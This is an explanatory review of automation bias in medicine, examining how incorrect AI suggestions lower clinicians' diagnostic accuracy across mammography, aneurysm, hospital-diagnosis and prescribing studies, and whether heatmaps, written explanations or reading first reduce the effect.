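# Automation bias: how incorrect AI advice lowers clinicians' diagnostic accuracy

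## What automation bias is and how its effect on accuracy is measured

Wrong advice from an AI system lowers clinicians' diagnostic accuracy in most experiments that have tested its effect. The drop ranges from a few percentage points to about sixty, and much of that variation comes from differences in the task and in the baseline researchers use for comparison.

Automation bias is a tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests that it may get worse when a radiologist is tired or a department is short of staff.

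Automation bias leads to commission errors, in which the clinician acts on a wrong suggestion, and omission errors, in which the clinician misses something the system did not flag. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, illustrates both with breast screening, where a specialist reads each woman's mammogram (a set of breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall her for more tests. The specialist makes a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless patch of tissue, and an omission error by clearing a woman with cancer because the software marked nothing. Omission errors are easier to overlook because there is no mark for the specialist to question.

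### From aviation to medicine

The idea of automation bias comes from research on pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe a 1990s study that put pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They defined the bias as using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared.

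In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested whether people with an automated aid miss events they would have caught without it. Eighty students did a simplified flight task, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes but that their gauges were always right. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with about 84. Because an aid can raise average accuracy while lowering it on the cases where the aid fails, average accuracy alone is a poor measure of automation bias.

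Long before modern AI, computers printed interpretations of heart tracings and prescribing software warned of drug interactions. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In that study, clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in a tenth of the cases.

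The best-studied of these older tools is computer-aided detection (CAD), which has marked suspicious areas on mammograms since 1998. Brady and colleagues explain that CAD software looked for features that engineers had defined by hand, such as the shape or texture of a lump, whereas current systems learn the features from large sets of images. The error rates of the old tools are therefore a poor guide to those of new ones. The old studies' findings about readers probably carry over better, because readers still do much the same task: they examine an image that the software may or may not have marked, then make a decision.

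One leading CAD product marked up to 90% of cancers but also placed about two marks on the average case, most of them false. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that readers learned from this to treat an unmarked film as probably normal. If so, they were using the software to rule cancer out, which its label warned against.

Controlled experiments in imaging still cover a narrow set of tasks. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* lists mammography, chest X-rays and pathology, and notes that nobody has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during a live scan.

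### How studies score a clinician

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the clinician correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the clinician correctly clears. Suppose a test set has mammograms from 30 women with cancer and 30 without. A reader who recalls 21 of the women with cancer for more tests and clears 27 of those without it has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Studies need both numbers because a reader who recalled everybody would have 100% sensitivity but 0% specificity. Omission errors lower sensitivity, while commission errors mostly lower specificity, at least when the wrong advice is a false alarm.

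Some mammogram studies score readers on BI-RADS instead. BI-RADS stands for Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (Saenz Rios, Movva and colleagues, 2020, *Current Available Computer-Aided Detection Catches Cancer but Requires a Human Operator*). Radiologists use this standard scale to rate how suspicious a mammogram is, from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer), with 0 for an incomplete examination and 6 for a cancer already proved by biopsy. Accuracy on this scale is a stricter measure than sensitivity, because a radiologist who answers 4 when the right answer is 5 counts as wrong, although either rating would normally lead to a biopsy.

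Outside imaging, researchers mostly use vignettes, written patient cases that stand in for live patients. Jabbour and colleagues tested biased models in hospital diagnosis this way. For a doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) put 20 prescribing vignettes to 26 British general practitioners. With vignettes, as with mammogram test sets, the researcher knows the right answer and can give wrong advice without hurting anyone. In ordinary practice, a radiologist who misses a cancer does not know it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that even a randomised trial can therefore count only the misses that surface later. Vignettes are less realistic, however, because there is no patient to question or examine and a careless answer has no consequences.

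### Three accuracy levels and two comparisons

An experiment on wrong advice can measure three things:

- unaided accuracy, the share of cases that clinicians get right with no AI suggestion;
- accuracy with correct advice;
- accuracy with wrong advice.

Two subtractions then give two quite different answers to the question of how much the wrong advice cost.

*Wrong-versus-right gap = accuracy with correct advice − accuracy with wrong advice*

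*Loss against unaided reading = unaided accuracy − accuracy with wrong advice*

In a hypothetical experiment, clinicians score 75% without advice, 85% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. Their score with wrong advice is 35 points lower than with correct advice, but 25 points lower than with no advice. The other 10 points are the benefit of correct advice, so using the 35-point gap to measure the harm of wrong advice overstates it.

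On a harder hypothetical task, clinicians might score 55% unaided, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. The gap between correct and wrong advice is again 35 points, but the wrong advice caused no loss, because clinicians scored the same without it. A study that reports only the gap can therefore show that clinicians respond to advice, but not that wrong advice lowered their accuracy.

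The three levels also settle when a system is worth having on average. In the first invented experiment, correct advice gains 10 points over unaided reading and wrong advice loses 25. The two balance when the system is wrong in 10 out of every 35 cases, or about 29%. Below that error rate clinicians do better with the system than without it, even though they do much worse whenever it fails. (The sum assumes that right and wrong advice fall on equally difficult cases, which real systems do not respect.)

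Published accounts sometimes fail to distinguish between comparing wrong advice with correct advice and comparing it with no advice. Sánchez's otherwise careful review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), says that radiologists' correct ratings "fell" under wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but the starting figure is accuracy with correct advice. The same caution applies to *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, which reports 62.5% accuracy when the system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. The difference is 22.5 points, but without a figure for unaided accuracy, it doesn't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy.

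Other experiments do include an unaided arm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong recommendations lowered accuracy below the unaided baseline in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compared correct alerts, incorrect alerts and no alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. These are relative changes in the number of errors, so they can't be compared directly with differences in percentage points. A rise of 86.6% could be from 10 errors per hundred to about 19, or from 40 to about 75.

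Goddard measured unaided accuracy differently, by having each doctor prescribe before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. Doctors switched from a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases, and from a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%. The 5.2% is a share of all cases, but the advice was wrong in only 30% of them. If all of those switches followed wrong advice, they occurred in about 17% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Even that figure may understate how often wrong advice misleads doctors, because these doctors had already committed to an answer before seeing it.

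### Hard cases and planted errors

In practice, diagnostic software tends to fail on cases that radiologists also find hard, such as cancers that are faint or hidden in dense tissue. When Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a British trial of 50 readers and 180 cases, they found that the errors of readers and software were strongly correlated. Computer-aided detection (CAD) tended to mark the cancers that readers would have recalled without it and to miss those that readers would also have missed. Readers' low accuracy on the cases the software gets wrong is therefore partly due to the difficulty of those cases.

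The same group's earlier experiments demonstrate the effect most clearly. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 cases with genuine CAD output. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and the researchers had chosen the set so that CAD had missed 20 of them. Readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, far fewer than expected. To find out whether the missing marks had misled them or the cancers were very hard to see, the researchers showed the same films to 19 other readers without the software.

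| What CAD had done with the cancer | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly | 81% | 90% | 9 points |
| Marked only the wrong area | 53% | 66% | 13 points |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% | 25 points |

On the unmarked cancers, readers with CAD did 25 percentage points worse than readers without it. Comparing the first group's results on the two sets of cancers, 81% and 21%, would overstate the effect at 60 points. Readers without CAD also show a 44-point difference between the same two sets, which cannot have come from advice.

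I̶t may be somewhat less.

The readers with CAD also did 9 points worse on the cancers that CAD had marked correctly, which is odd if the software was the only difference between the groups. That gap could be chance. But the researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, and if the readers with CAD were simply more reluctant to recall patients, the missing marks lowered performance by closer to 16 points than 25. After six senior readers reviewed the films, Alberdi and colleagues also judged six of the cancers to be probably undetectable. With those removed, recall of the unmarked cancers was 33% with CAD and 54% without, a loss of 21 points.

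Having the same people read the films with and without AI avoids comparing mismatched groups. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers went through 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The 32-point drop is a rough figure because the study had only ten readers and the researchers chose a test set with many AI errors, but case difficulty can't explain it.

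The other remedy is to introduce errors deliberately. If the experimenter chooses at random which cases get wrong advice, both sides of the comparison will include hard and easy cases. Goddard did this with her vignettes. Zheng and colleagues showed seven radiologists digitised mammograms, either without marks or with marks altered to create four levels of CAD performance. Alberdi and colleagues report that the radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas as the marks got worse.

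Planting errors in the AI's advice distorts the measured effect. Some planted errors fall on easy cases where a real system would seldom fail, and clinicians can easily reject those. Planted errors are also usually far more common than real ones, and people who notice an aid's mistakes tend to lose trust in it quickly. Both would make the measured effect too small, though the absence of real patients may make it too large. Planted errors are better for testing whether wrong advice causes harm, while naturally occurring errors give a better idea of which patients it would harm.

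### Automation bias and false information in general

If clinicians are less accurate with incorrect AI advice than with no advice, the advice did harm, but not necessarily because it came from an AI. A colleague who confidently names the wrong diagnosis might do just as much harm. One experiment that Sánchez reviews suggests this. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent. To isolate a bias towards machines, a study needs to compare AI advice with the same advice from a human.

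The word "bias" fits the aviation experiments better. Skitka's students knew their gauges were infallible, so they had clear grounds to reject the aid when it contradicted the gauges. A radiologist has only an ambiguous film and a tool that is usually right. Giving weight to the tool may be sensible and still lead to a wrong answer when the tool is wrong, which is one reason the term is disputed. Whatever the error is called, the consequence for a patient whose cancer goes unrecalled is the same, and researchers can measure the error by how much accuracy falls compared with unaided reading.

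## Mammogram readers given wrong AI suggestions

The largest drops in accuracy come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with help from what they believed was a new AI system. Inexperienced readers chose the right category about 80% of the time when the system suggested it, and about 20% when the system suggested a wrong one.

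The researchers chose the suggestions themselves, without using an AI system, and presented them in an interface that appeared to analyse each image. Screenshots in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, show that the interface also displayed a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the kind that marks which parts of an image most influenced a model's output.

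Each radiologist read 50 mammograms. Every suggestion was correct for the first ten, which gave readers a reason to trust the system. For 12 of the remaining 40, the researchers suggested a wrong category. The table shows the share of mammograms readers rated correctly. Group sizes and experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

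| Readers | Average mammography experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| 5 very experienced | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The last column is a wrong-versus-right gap. Nobody in the experiment read without suggestions, so the loss against unaided reading is unknown.

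Without a baseline, it is also hard to tell how much experience protected readers from wrong suggestions. Suppose that inexperienced readers would have scored 50% on their own and very experienced readers 75%. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered both groups' scores by about 30 percentage points, and the very experienced readers would have scored higher only because they were more accurate to begin with. All three groups scored about 80% with correct suggestions, which would be consistent with different baselines, since the weakest readers had the most to gain from good advice.

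Still, the novices seem to have deferred more. When the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced readers moved further towards it, averaging 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced group also gave the system's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own BI-RADS skills a 2, so they had good reason to defer.

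Dratsch and colleagues scored whether readers chose the exact BI-RADS category, so their percentages count harmless errors together with errors that would send a healthy woman for a biopsy or a woman with cancer home. However, the effect of wrong advice is not always smaller when studies measure management decisions instead. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, BI-RADS accuracy was 72.7% with correct AI risk estimates and 62.0% with wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Correct management decisions fell further, from 84.0% to 67.3% of cases. Accuracy declined among residents early in their training but held steady among advanced residents.

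The gap in that simulation is far smaller than the one Dratsch and colleagues found. One possible reason is that readers can copy a suggested category but have to work one out from a risk estimate.

The 30% error rate in the main set also makes the figures hard to apply to practice. Sánchez points out that this rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Sánchez treats the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but does not estimate how much accuracy they would lose in routine screening.

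### Cancers that a real product missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) is an eye-tracking study of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They first read 60 mammograms without AI, which provided a baseline for measuring any loss of accuracy. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial tool from Lunit, which scores suspicious areas from 0 to 100 and marked any that scored 10 or more.

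The tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something in 14 of the 20 women without cancer. On the 14 missed cancers, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when working alone to 39% with the AI, or from about ten cancers caught to five or six.

Eye tracking offers a partial explanation. On the missed cancers, readers made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) with AI than without it, at 0.44 versus 0.47 per second. On the false alarms, their fixations were slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 versus 0.56 seconds. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract and Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) both report them for the false alarms.

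Taib and colleagues infer that readers overlooked the cancer because they searched less thoroughly when the software failed to highlight the right area. That may be part of the explanation, but the change in gaze was less than one fixation over a 25-second reading, while detection fell by almost half. Some readers may well have looked straight at the cancer and decided it was nothing, which a count of fixations can't show.

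AI marks can also direct readers' attention to lesions. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without a different commercial tool. Hall (2025) reports that they looked longer at areas containing lesions when they had the AI, but their sensitivity and specificity did not change. These results average over the tool's correct and incorrect output, so they don't rule out a large drop in sensitivity for cancers that a tool misses.

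### Deference or reluctance to recall

Readers in the British study did better with AI on the 14 healthy women whose mammograms the tool had wrongly marked. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The typical reader wrongly recalled 11 of these women when working alone and eight or nine when using the tool.

Simple deference can't explain this, because readers who did whatever the marks suggested would have recalled more of these women. In both results, readers recalled fewer people, whether or not they had cancer. Perhaps the readers had just become less willing to recall anyone.

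Every reader worked without AI first, so the effect of the software can't be separated from any change in the readers' habits over the six weeks. The readers may also have deferred to the AI's scores rather than its marks. AuntMinnie reproduces a normal mammogram on which the tool placed three marks, two scoring 35 out of 100 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. The study counts this case as a false alarm by the AI, but a reader could reasonably take a score of 35 as reassurance.

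A Swedish experiment with software from the same company shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists shared the reading. Two read each mammogram separately, and if either was suspicious, a pair discussed whether to recall the woman. They went through the whole set without AI and then, after a six-week break, with the software's scores and marks visible.

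| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists, 2010–2013 | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| Software alone | 69% | 96% |

The study radiologists had not been told that half the women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common it was and became more willing to recall women. The software's threshold stayed at a score of 40, which gave it the same specificity as an average radiologist in ordinary screening. When the radiologists could see the software's output, their results moved closer to the software's on both measures.

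Between the two sessions, the readers dropped 168 suspicions and added six. The woman was healthy in 111 of the 168 dropped cases and had cancer in the other 57. Readers had rated 161 of the dropped suspicions 3 on a five-point scale, so the software mostly changed judgements that were already uncertain. After discussion, the team missed 39 cancers with AI that they had caught without it, and caught 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. Invasive cancers of 15 mm or less accounted for 15 of that net loss.

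Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. A reader can drift towards the AI's threshold, which means fewer mistakes of one type but more of another, or can rely on the AI so heavily that mistakes of every type increase. Both their own results and the British results look like drift. The loss was much larger in the British results, as expected when researchers select cancers the software missed.

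In the British study, recalls of healthy women with false marks fell by 18 points and recalls of women with missed cancers fell by 32. If drift toward a general reluctance to recall accounted for 18 points in both groups, about 14 would remain as the effect of the software failing to mark a cancer. This is only a rough guess, because subtracting medians is imprecise and low scores on the false alarms may themselves have lowered recalls. Taib and colleagues also found that eye movements changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, which is slight evidence against a general change.

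Drift towards the software's threshold matters less in ordinary screening than in these test sets, and could even help. The original radiologists flagged 64% of the cancers before any discussion, at a specificity of 96%. The software alone flagged 69% at the same specificity, so drift would not have reduced the number of cancers flagged overall. The randomised MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, found more cancers with AI-supported reading. A woman is still worse off if the software misses her cancer and dissuades a radiologist who would otherwise have recalled her.

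Taib and colleagues advise vendors to set the software to miss as few cancers as possible, since readers can dismiss false alarms. But readers' better specificity does not prove that they can tell false marks from true ones if they were recalling fewer women overall. Median reading time also rose from 25 seconds on cases with no marks to 34 seconds on cases with four or more, and the researchers warn against changes that would add marks.

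### How far experience protects

The clearest evidence that experience helps comes from brain scans. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms on 20 scans, with and without a commercial AI tool. On half the scans, the tool had raised at least one false alarm during routine use by mistaking harmless features, such as loops in a vessel, for aneurysms.

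Each reader saw every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, and each session mixed scans with AI and scans without it. Practice or a change of habits between sessions therefore can't easily account for the results, which makes the design stronger in this respect than that of the British and Swedish studies. Like Dratsch and colleagues, the researchers began with a few cases in which the AI was right, to build trust.

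Each group had three readers, who together made 30 ratings of the places where the AI had raised a false alarm. Without AI, the inexperienced readers, who had at most a year of neuroradiology experience, were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of the 30 ratings. When shown the false alarm, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of nine. Moderately experienced readers were certain 18 times without AI and 14 times with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The very experienced neuroradiologists were certain 19 times both with and without AI.

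The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the tool. They found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the tool. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although with so few scans that drop might also be due to chance. A department that kept the AI from its trainees because of the false alarms would give up a large improvement in detection.

Kim and colleagues agree with Dratsch and colleagues that wrong suggestions sway the least experienced readers most, but their results for experts differ. Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced mammogram readers were 37 points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with correct ones, while the accuracy of Kim and colleagues' neuroradiologists did not change. Part of the difference arises because Kim and colleagues compared false alarms with unaided reading, which leaves out any benefit of correct advice. The tasks differ too. A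 neuroradiologist can inspect a marked vessel and recognise a harmless loop, whereas choosing between two BI-RADS categories is a matter of judgement even for a specialist. Kim and colleagues also had only three experts rating ten false alarms each, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

Experience seems to reduce reliance on AI in other specialties. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI. They abandoned a correct initial judgement after wrong advice in 7% of what the study calls consultations. Participants with more experience or more confidence in their own ability relied less on the AI.

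The British screening readers had a median of 14 years' experience, at least as much as the experts in the other imaging studies, but they still missed far more of the cancers that the software had missed. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser notes that experienced readers handled false alarms well but showed automation bias when the software overlooked a cancer.

Experience may protect readers mainly against false alarms. A false alarm directs an expert to a particular spot to assess, but an expert can find a cancer the software misses only by searching the whole image as if the software were not there. This remains a conjecture, because the British study had no novices for comparison and Kim and colleagues did not test missed aneurysms. Many of the readers in Kim and colleagues' study assumed that the manufacturer must have tuned the software to catch nearly everything,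 and they worried little about what it might miss.

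## Biased models in hospital diagnosis, and whether explanations help

If clinicians could see how an AI system reached its answer, they might notice when it was wrong. For this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make their models' logic open to review, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. A biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with unaided judgement, and showing them the model's heatmaps made no significant difference to that loss.

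Each clinician assessed nine vignettes of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't get enough oxygen into the blood or enough carbon dioxide out of it. The vignettes gave symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) was a cause, since more than one can be present. The Hospitalist reports that clinicians assessed the first two vignettes without AI, to measure their unaided accuracy, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

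### Three built-in biases

Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model, which was reasonably accurate. The other three used a systematically biased model, which errs in a consistent direction for a type of patient. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three versions of the biased model, and each clinician saw only one. One version always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Another always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third did so for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each version gave the standard prediction for the other two diagnoses.

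Unaided accuracy was 73%. The table shows how far each model moved it, in percentage points.

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The figures for the biased model show how much accuracy fell compared with diagnosis without AI, a comparison Dratsch and colleagues could not make in their mammogram experiment. The figures may understate the harm from biased predictions. The Hospitalist's account defines accuracy as correct diagnoses divided by all assessments. If those assessments include the two diagnoses for which the biased model gave its standard prediction, the loss on the third must have been well over 11 points.

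Clinicians mainly lost specificity, as expected, because every built-in error was a false alarm. If a patient over 80 did have pneumonia, the biased prediction happened to be right, so following it did no harm.

Real models can also underestimate a patient's risk. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior researchers, gives the example of a model trained on records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model could learn to rate women's risk as low, and clinicians who trusted it would miss more cases. The hospital experiment did not test this kind of bias, but the British screening results suggest that clinicians cope worse when AI misses disease than when it raises a false alarm.

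### What the heatmaps changed

The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see a heatmap of the chest X-ray with each prediction. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted features that are not evidence of pneumonia, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

Heatmaps raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the standard model and by 2.3 points with the biased one (the table appears to show 2.2 because of rounding). If clinicians had used the heatmaps to catch the bias, the gain with the biased model should have been much larger than the gain with the standard one. Even if the 2.3-point gain is real, it recovers only a fifth of the accuracy lost with the biased model.

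Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased. A clinician who doesn't know this may find it odd that a heatmap highlights the bones, but not conclude that the prediction is worthless. The researchers also suggest that clinicians may need more practice with heatmaps, or that text would explain a model better than pictures. The participants were clinicians who treat patients, and specialists whose job is reading images might have benefited more from the heatmaps.

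### Heatmaps for breast radiologists

A 2026 study from the European Institute of Oncology in Milan did find a large benefit from heatmaps among specialists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's BI-RADS-style ratings by one category without telling the readers. When the AI's rating came first, readers followed the altered ratings in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them.

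The effect is smaller in the study's adjusted models, where the odds ratio of 0.56 would lower 36% to about 24% rather than 18%. That is still a much better result than the hospital clinicians achieved.

The order of the phases could explain much of the difference. Jabbour and colleagues compared people who saw heatmaps with people who did not, whereas every radiologist in Milan saw heatmaps last. By then they were reading each mammogram for the third time and had already used an AI that was wrong in 30% of cases in one session. A month is long enough to forget most of the films, but a reader who had noticed several of the AI's mistakes might well remember to be careful. The radiologists were not simply ignoring the AI's advice, since their accuracy on the unaltered cases rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% in the last phase.

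Expertise is a less convincing explanation, although a breast radiologist can judge whether a highlighted area looks suspicious and a hospital doctor may not be able to do the same on a chest X-ray. In Milan, the least experienced pair of readers improved most. The share of altered ratings they followed fell from 41.7% to 20.0%, while the most experienced pair's share fell from 30.0% to about one in six. If reading a heatmap took expertise, the most experienced pair should have improved more. However, they also had fewer errors to correct, and each pair contributed only 60 of these cases.

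The heatmaps may also have contradicted the altered ratings. They came from Grad-CAM, a common method that computes a heatmap by working backwards from the model's output. If the researchers changed only the rating, the heatmap still reflected the original rating. A reader might then have seen a rating of "probably benign" beside a heatmap that highlighted a mass, and become suspicious. When a real model errs, the heatmap and the wrong rating come from the same calculation, so they are less likely to conflict.

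In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to rate 15 mammograms with an AI suggestion for each breast. Of the 30 suggestions, 8 were wrong. Some radiologists saw only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and some could open both a heatmap and a chart of features such as density and the patient's age. Diagnostic errors did not differ significantly between these groups. Across the whole experiment, radiologists chose the right category 78% of the time after a correct suggestion and 28% after a wrong one.

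These readers were radiologists, and they opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they had one, so a lack of image training or interest doesn't explain the result. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand over the areas most likely to look abnormal, and some of them probably contradicted the wrong ratings too. However, more than half of the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so they were less specialised than the Milan readers. The researchers also split the 92 participants into seven groups, four of which were for a separate test of attitudes to AI, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

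The fixed order, in which all six readers saw the heatmaps last, seems the most likely reason the Milan study found a large benefit. Both experiments that randomly assigned people to see heatmaps or not found no significant benefit.

Grad-CAM heatmaps also may not be accurate enough to halve readers' errors. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review by the same Milan group (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026), describes a benchmark that checked whether the hottest point of a heatmap fell on the lesion. Grad-CAM scored 0.41, where 1 would mean a hit every time, and two related methods scored 0.30 and 0.35. None of the 14 studies in the review tested whether explanations helped readers.

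### Reading first and seeing the AI second

For half of the altered cases in Milan, readers saw the AI's rating only after reading the case themselves. They still changed a correct first impression to the AI's wrong rating in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%), compared with 65 cases in which they followed the AI after seeing its rating first.

Even that small difference may overstate the benefit of reading first. In all 61 cases, the reader was right before seeing the AI's advice and wrong afterward. The 65 probably include some errors that readers would have made without the AI, since readers often disagree by one category on this scale.

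Pesapane, the study's lead researcher, nonetheless recommends answering before seeing the AI's advice. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. Older research gives the recommendation some support. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite experiments in which a poor computer-aided detection system did significant harm when readers could see its marks from the start, and they judge the risk lower when the marks come after a first reading. The doctors in Goddard's prescribing study, who also answered first, seem to have switched to wrong advice about half as often as the Milan radiologists.

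Good advice may also be less useful when doctors see it late. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. But in a more recent randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved clinicians' diagnoses whether its opinion came first or second. That result concerns average performance, so it is only weak evidence about cases where the AI was wrong.

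If clinicians write down their initial reading before seeing the AI's advice, the department can see how often the advice led them to change a correct answer, which is otherwise invisible in routine work.

### Written explanations

Spitzer and colleagues have since directly tested Jabbour and colleagues' suggestion that text might work better than heatmaps. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans, and asked them to type in a diagnosis. One group worked alone. The others had advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, with its mistakes left in. The advice came in one of three formats: a plain answer with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

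| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first item) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

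The last column of the table doesn't support the conclusion that step-by-step reasoning exposed errors, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses as often with that reasoning as with a plain answer. Step-by-step explanations look protective only when compared with the ranked list. It seems more likely that the list made wrong answers more persuasive, while the reasoning left them about as persuasive as a plain answer did.

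This result rests on few wrong answers. GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases when it explained step by step and in five when it gave a plain answer, and these were not all the same cases. A modest protective effect could therefore have gone unnoticed.

Most of the gain probably came from the cases where GPT-4 was right. Its step-by-step answers were correct in one more case than its plain ones, which could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points between the two groups. Radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses more readily with step-by-step reasoning, even if the reasoning was faulty. When the diagnosis was correct but the explanation was wrong, they followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time in the step-by-step group and 81.2% in the plain group. Perhaps they recognised the right diagnosis themselves, but people checking the argument closely would have rejected the advice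 more often.

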